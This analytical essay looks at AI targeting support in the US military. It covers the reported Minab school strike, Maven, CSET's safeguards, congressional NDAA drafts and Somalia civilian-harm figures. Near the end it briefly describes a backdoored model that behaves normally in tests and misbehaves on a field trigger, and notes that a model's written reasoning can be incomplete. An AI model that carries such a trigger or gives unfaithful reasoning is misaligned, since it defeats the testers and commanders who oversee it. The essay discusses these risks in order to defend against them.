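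In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded". If The Decoder's account is right, the people who approved the strike never had the chance to heed them. But CNN's sources said they did have another warning, because alerts in the targeting databases marked intelligence about possible targets in Iran as severely out of date. According to these sources, senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, also from CNN's sources, that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

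The two reports are compatible because the 2019 note concerned this site and the alerts concerned the age of the data. An alert about old data would have given a commander a reason to look again, even though it would not have identified the building as a school. The school had a website and had been visible online for years. However, the claim that commanders bypassed the alerts rests on three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it.

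The Decoder cites reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and that US forces struck more than 3,000 in the first days. It also cites a Wall Street Journal warning that oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

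US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. The building was a fixed target, and the United States chose when the war would start. Commanders may have felt great pressure, but far less than a ship's crew with a missile approaching. The strike therefore fits CSET's warning about organisations much better than its argument that extreme situations can justify relying more on machines.

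### The dispute over AI's role

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a March report for Semafor, Albergotti (2026) blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

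Bloomberg later reported a larger role for AI, citing officials in September who named overreliance on it among the failures. *Failure of Intelligence and Technology* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language summary by the Ukrainian outlet Focus, lists outdated data, satellite images and Maven as elements of the error. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

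This disagreement may partly come from looking at different stages of the process. People could have put the building on the list years earlier, and Maven could then have recommended it from that list. This is consistent with Semafor's description of Maven as a platform that can suggest targets and help staff rank them. In that case, the software repeated a human error and perhaps made the listing look recently checked. Semafor's article also appeared months before the reports about the 2019 note and the bypassed alerts, and much of it describes what reviewers would normally have done, not what they did at Minab.

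David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, but it does not rule out automation bias, which can only occur when a person has the final say. To show that it occurred here, investigators would need evidence that reviewers accepted Maven's recommendation without a check they would otherwise have made. CNN's account suggests a different failure, in which the software gave a correct warning and commanders overrode it. Both could have happened if staff trusted the list of recommended targets and ignored the alerts about its age. No public account indicates that a misleading explanation from an LLM persuaded anyone to approve this target, so the brief's first concern remains untested at Minab.

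The Pentagon's inquiry could answer some of these questions. The investigating officer submitted findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the war. In July, Cohen's sources said the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review, and that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defense secretary's advisers would hold the inquiry back until at least 3 November, although it had been almost finished for months. The inquiry's report was still unpublished when Petraeus spoke on 23 October. Until the Pentagon releases it, outsiders can't tell what Maven displayed about the building, who saw the alerts, or how long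 anyone spent on the decision.

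## The five recommendations and what has become of them

The reported failures at Minab involved records, alerts and staffing more than algorithms. CSET's five recommendations address problems of that kind, and each adapts a practice that armed forces already use for weapons or safety. Since April 2025 the Pentagon has given many more people access to AI, while much of the public work on safeguards has taken place in Congress.

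Congress sets defence policy every year in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The fiscal year 2026 act is law. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviewed the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal year 2027 act in July, before either chamber had passed its version. The chambers usually agree on a compromise in December or January. Just Security traces the Senate's provisions to bills that individual senators introduced in May and June, so their resemblance to CSET's advice doesn't show that CSET influenced them.

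### Limits on when and where to use a system

Under the first recommendation, a commander authorises a system for a set time, place and purpose, and revises or withdraws the authorisation when conditions change enough to affect accuracy. Commanders already issue special instructions that widen or narrow permission to use weapons. Probasco and colleagues model the recommendation on the protocol that limits automatic fire by the Navy's Close-in Weapon System. A similar rule for decision support would guard against context shift and against the habit of using a convenient tool for every task.

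Unlike the gun, Maven has more than one function. A headquarters that switched it off would lose its map of friendly forces as well as its target recommendations, so criteria for Maven would have to cover each function separately. For example, a commander might keep the map running in a snowstorm but suspend automatic recognition of vehicles.

Maven's recent growth has followed demand. In September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said "Everybody wants this", as Harper reports, and the department was extending Maven to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau. The department had raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. Maven's planned move to a program of record would secure its funding but would not determine when a unit should use it.

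The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets to a person, a gap that IAPS wants the Pentagon to close. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Democrats in Congress feared that the update would weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The press does not appear to have reported a new version since, though the department may have issued one.

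Section 1524 of the House draft would extend the directive to software for operational planning, target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to engage. In Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank called this a "big change". Section 1647 of the Senate draft would sort autonomous weapons and targeting AI into two risk tiers, each requiring its own level of human judgment. Both drafts would set limits for the whole department, whereas CSET leaves them to the commander.

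### Qualified operators and certified units

Qualification applies to individual operators. Probasco and colleagues recommend classroom study followed by practice that starts in safe settings. Operators involved in lethal decisions could also take an examination, after which the unit's commander would formally qualify them for a particular role. The researchers' early model is the Responsible AI Training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. This kind of training addresses automation bias and misplaced trust in an LLM's explanations, provided the examination tests whether people notice wrong answers as well as whether they can use the software.

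The Senate draft would require proficiency training, including practice in questioning, overriding and disengaging AI. Just Security found that the senators' bills don't describe what effective training should contain or how it should counter automation bias. One bill, from Senators Kelly and Cotton, would have the Pentagon study which human skills AI strengthens or weakens. IAPS proposes training commanders and technical staff as well as operators. Training commanders would have mattered at Minab, where they reportedly bypassed the alerts.

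CSET recommends that leaders certify whole units, checking frequently or even continuously that each can use its AI system to carry out the commander's intent, much as armies already certify artillery crews. Each unit would log how it used the system and how well the system worked, and share the results with data scientists, operations analysts and testing experts. Repeated checks would catch a decline in the system's accuracy or the unit's skill that a single test before deployment can't reveal.

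An enemy's behaviour can cause such a decline. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof describes a test in which eight US Marines fooled a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree.

The software also changes. In a June 2026 court filing described by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's workflows during the Iran war. According to earlier reports, Maven used Anthropic's Claude. Different models can make different mistakes, so a unit that has learned to catch one model's errors needs to be tested again when the supplier changes.

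The 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. It also creates a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. IAPS calls for more testing in the meantime. The framework would help a unit choose its software but would not show whether the unit's staff can use that software well.

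Some Senate proposals come closer to CSET's idea of testing people and machines together. Senator Schiff's bill would require tests of how people interact with the software, in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Senator Slotkin's bill would ban certain autonomous weapons and let the secretary of defense waive the ban only after proof that a system's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's. A low error rate for the software alone would not show how often an operator catches its remaining errors.

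### A Responsible AI officer

Probasco and colleagues recommend that units add a Responsible AI officer to the safety officers they already have. The officer would teach others in the unit about the software's limits, pass on new research and guidance, and report incidents to a higher authority. The role is meant to help operators who notice a strange result and may not know whether others have seen it or whom to tell.

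Proposals to name a responsible person usually have a different purpose. Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and IAPS makes a similar recommendation. A commander can stop a strike but may have reasons to play down a mistake. A unit could also use a safety officer, who would have less power but would be freer to admit that something went wrong because they report outside the unit.

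The Pentagon could cut responsible AI officers, as it cut its work on civilian harm, unless Congress wrote the post into law. After publishing an action plan in August 2022, the department hired about 166 people to help prevent and investigate harm to civilians. Crootof writes that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the department eliminated the positions and scrapped the policies. Just Security reports that the policies survive on paper but that their resources have drastically diminished.

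### Incident records and the Somalia figures

The fifth recommendation is that the Responsible AI officer write up flaws in the software and mistakes by its users, as safety officers often do after accidents. The reports would go into a central repository that operators, developers and researchers could search. When the brief came out, the Pentagon was still working on a process for documenting harms from AI. Probasco and colleagues also want some reports made public. They argue that this could help other armed forces avoid the same error and make it easier to explain a malfunction that another country might mistake for an attack.

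An analysis of strikes in Somalia shows what outsiders can and can't learn without such records. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Project Maven's image recognition reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version in The Intercept:

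| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Much of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with numbers this small, an increase of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed.

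A looser rule on strikes is a rival explanation. In March 2017 Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner explained on Democracy Now! that US forces then needed only reasonable certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, where before they had needed near certainty. The looser rule took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so it covered part of the first period and all of the second. It could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Without knowing which strikes used Maven, Shabibi could not compare them with the others, so the figures can't show that AI caused the harm.

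A log of AI's part in each strike would allow the missing comparison, but the Pentagon may not have one. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI had been involved. The Pentagon can publish findings about harm when Congress requires it to. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report required by Congress in which the department acknowledged those deaths in Yemen.

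Both NDAA drafts for 2027 include incident reporting. Section 1647 of the Senate draft would create a repository for failures of autonomous weapons and military AI, and section 1502 of the House draft would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Just Security notes that most of the senators' separate bills focus on technical failures and that few require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on software. Senator Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists poisoned training data, compromised suppliers and security flaws. A repository with only those categories might leave out Minab, where the software reportedly gave a correct warning.

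### People as the last line of defence

Probasco and colleagues call humans "the last line of defense" for ensuring forces use these systems appropriately and lawfully. They also warn that people defer to machines, which seems to make this final safeguard a known weak point. Crootof writes that "ensuring a human is in the loop is not a solution."

Witnesses made a similar argument to members of Congress on 16 September 2026. They warned that human approval may not give people real control as AI leaves them less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, among others.

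Crootof's main example is the USS Vincennes. She counts automation bias as a primary cause of the disaster because the Aegis system marked the airliner with the symbol for an Iranian fighter, and the crew accepted this despite evidence against it. Since the crew also misread the system's correct altitude data, trusting the system more or less in general would not have been enough.

CSET's recommendations go well beyond having a person click "approve", covering what that person has practised, whether the unit has passed a test, and who studies the results. A certifying team could insert known errors into an exercise, run it at wartime speed and count how many the operators catch. If the operators caught few, the commander would have a reason to slow the work down or suspend the function being tested.

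This reply holds only if training and testing change how people behave under fire, and the comparison of Patriot with Aegis is weak evidence that they do. But removing people from the decision instead would leave nobody to catch the software's mistakes.

### Problems beyond a commander's reach

IAPS directs its recommendations at the Pentagon because a commander can't rebuild a national target database, rewrite a supplier's contract or change policy for the whole department. Besides training and a named person accountable for each engagement, it asks for careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, legal review of decision support systems, research on reliability and security, and common standards for buying these systems.

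A unit could pass certification without discovering some of the dangers IAPS describes. For example, an adversary might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in every exercise and misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears in the field. Detecting this kind of sabotage takes specialists with access to the model and its supply chain.

IAPS also wants suppliers to provide faithful, readable records of a model's reasoning. Such records would help investigators, but Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. For now, the Pentagon would do better to also keep the source data, the model's output and a record of the operator's actions.

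Procurement can also remove a check that a supplier tried to provide. In February 2026 Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company wanted in its contract. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with OpenAI. Crootof sees the dispute as a warning that companies can't be relied on to prevent inappropriate use, because most have every incentive to promote their products.

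The objection shows that CSET's advice is incomplete, but the advice still has some use. A commander who can't correct a database can refuse to strike on the basis of an old entry or to use a function that nobody has tested. The central repository already depends on the department, and in practice the supply of trained operators and testers does too.

### The cost in speed

Soldiers describe fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has an advantage. A former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, quoted by KTVZ, said AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed of that cycle. Hegseth told senators "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Good Morning America, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, 2026). A commander who waits for an extra check may lose a moving target or leave friendly troops exposed. William Bender, a retired Air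 Force general who supports oversight by Congress, told Air and Space Forces Magazine that the difficulty will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as AI improves.

Much of CSET's advice takes little time to follow in battle, because units train and certify beforehand and software can keep the logs. Reviewing individual targets does take time, but it can require only a modest number of staff. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. An extra half hour of one analyst's time on each would add up to 171 hours a day, or about 22 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The true number would be higher, because staff would also have to review targets that they later rejected. They can review fixed targets, such as buildings, before a war starts.

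Speed and care also conflict less than the objection assumes. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations missions fell, their success rate rose. This doesn't prove that extra checks caused the success, but every strike on the wrong building also wastes a weapon and a crew's time.

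### The recommendations applied to Minab

Public accounts describe several failures before the school strike, and different recommendations bear on each:

| Reported failure | Measure most likely to help | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | Responsible AI officer | The fault lay in a records system, which an AI officer might not cover |
| Later reviews left the record unchanged | Unit certification | Testers would have had to check the data as well as the software |
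| Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Criteria for use | Commanders could waive their own rule |
| Staff may have accepted Maven's recommendation without a proper check | Operator qualification | Investigators have not published evidence of what staff checked |
| The military had too few experienced targeting staff | Unit certification | A test can expose a shortage but can't fill it |

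Criteria for use had the best chance of preventing the strike. Target vetting is now optional, but a commander could have made it compulsory for any fixed target with an alert that its intelligence was out of date. Staff would then have had to look at the building again, and its website or a recent satellite image could have shown them that it was a school. Commanders who wanted targets quickly might have set the rule aside, as they reportedly did with the alerts. That would be harder if each exception needed approval from a higher headquarters and a record of it went to someone outside the chain of command.

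An incident repository would probably have done little before the strike, because an outdated entry looks like an incident only after someone acts on it. Aviation safety programmes address this problem by collecting reports of near misses, and a military repository could similarly collect reports of records that analysts find wrong. After the strike, a repository could help analysts look for other sites where a note about a change of use never reached the target database.
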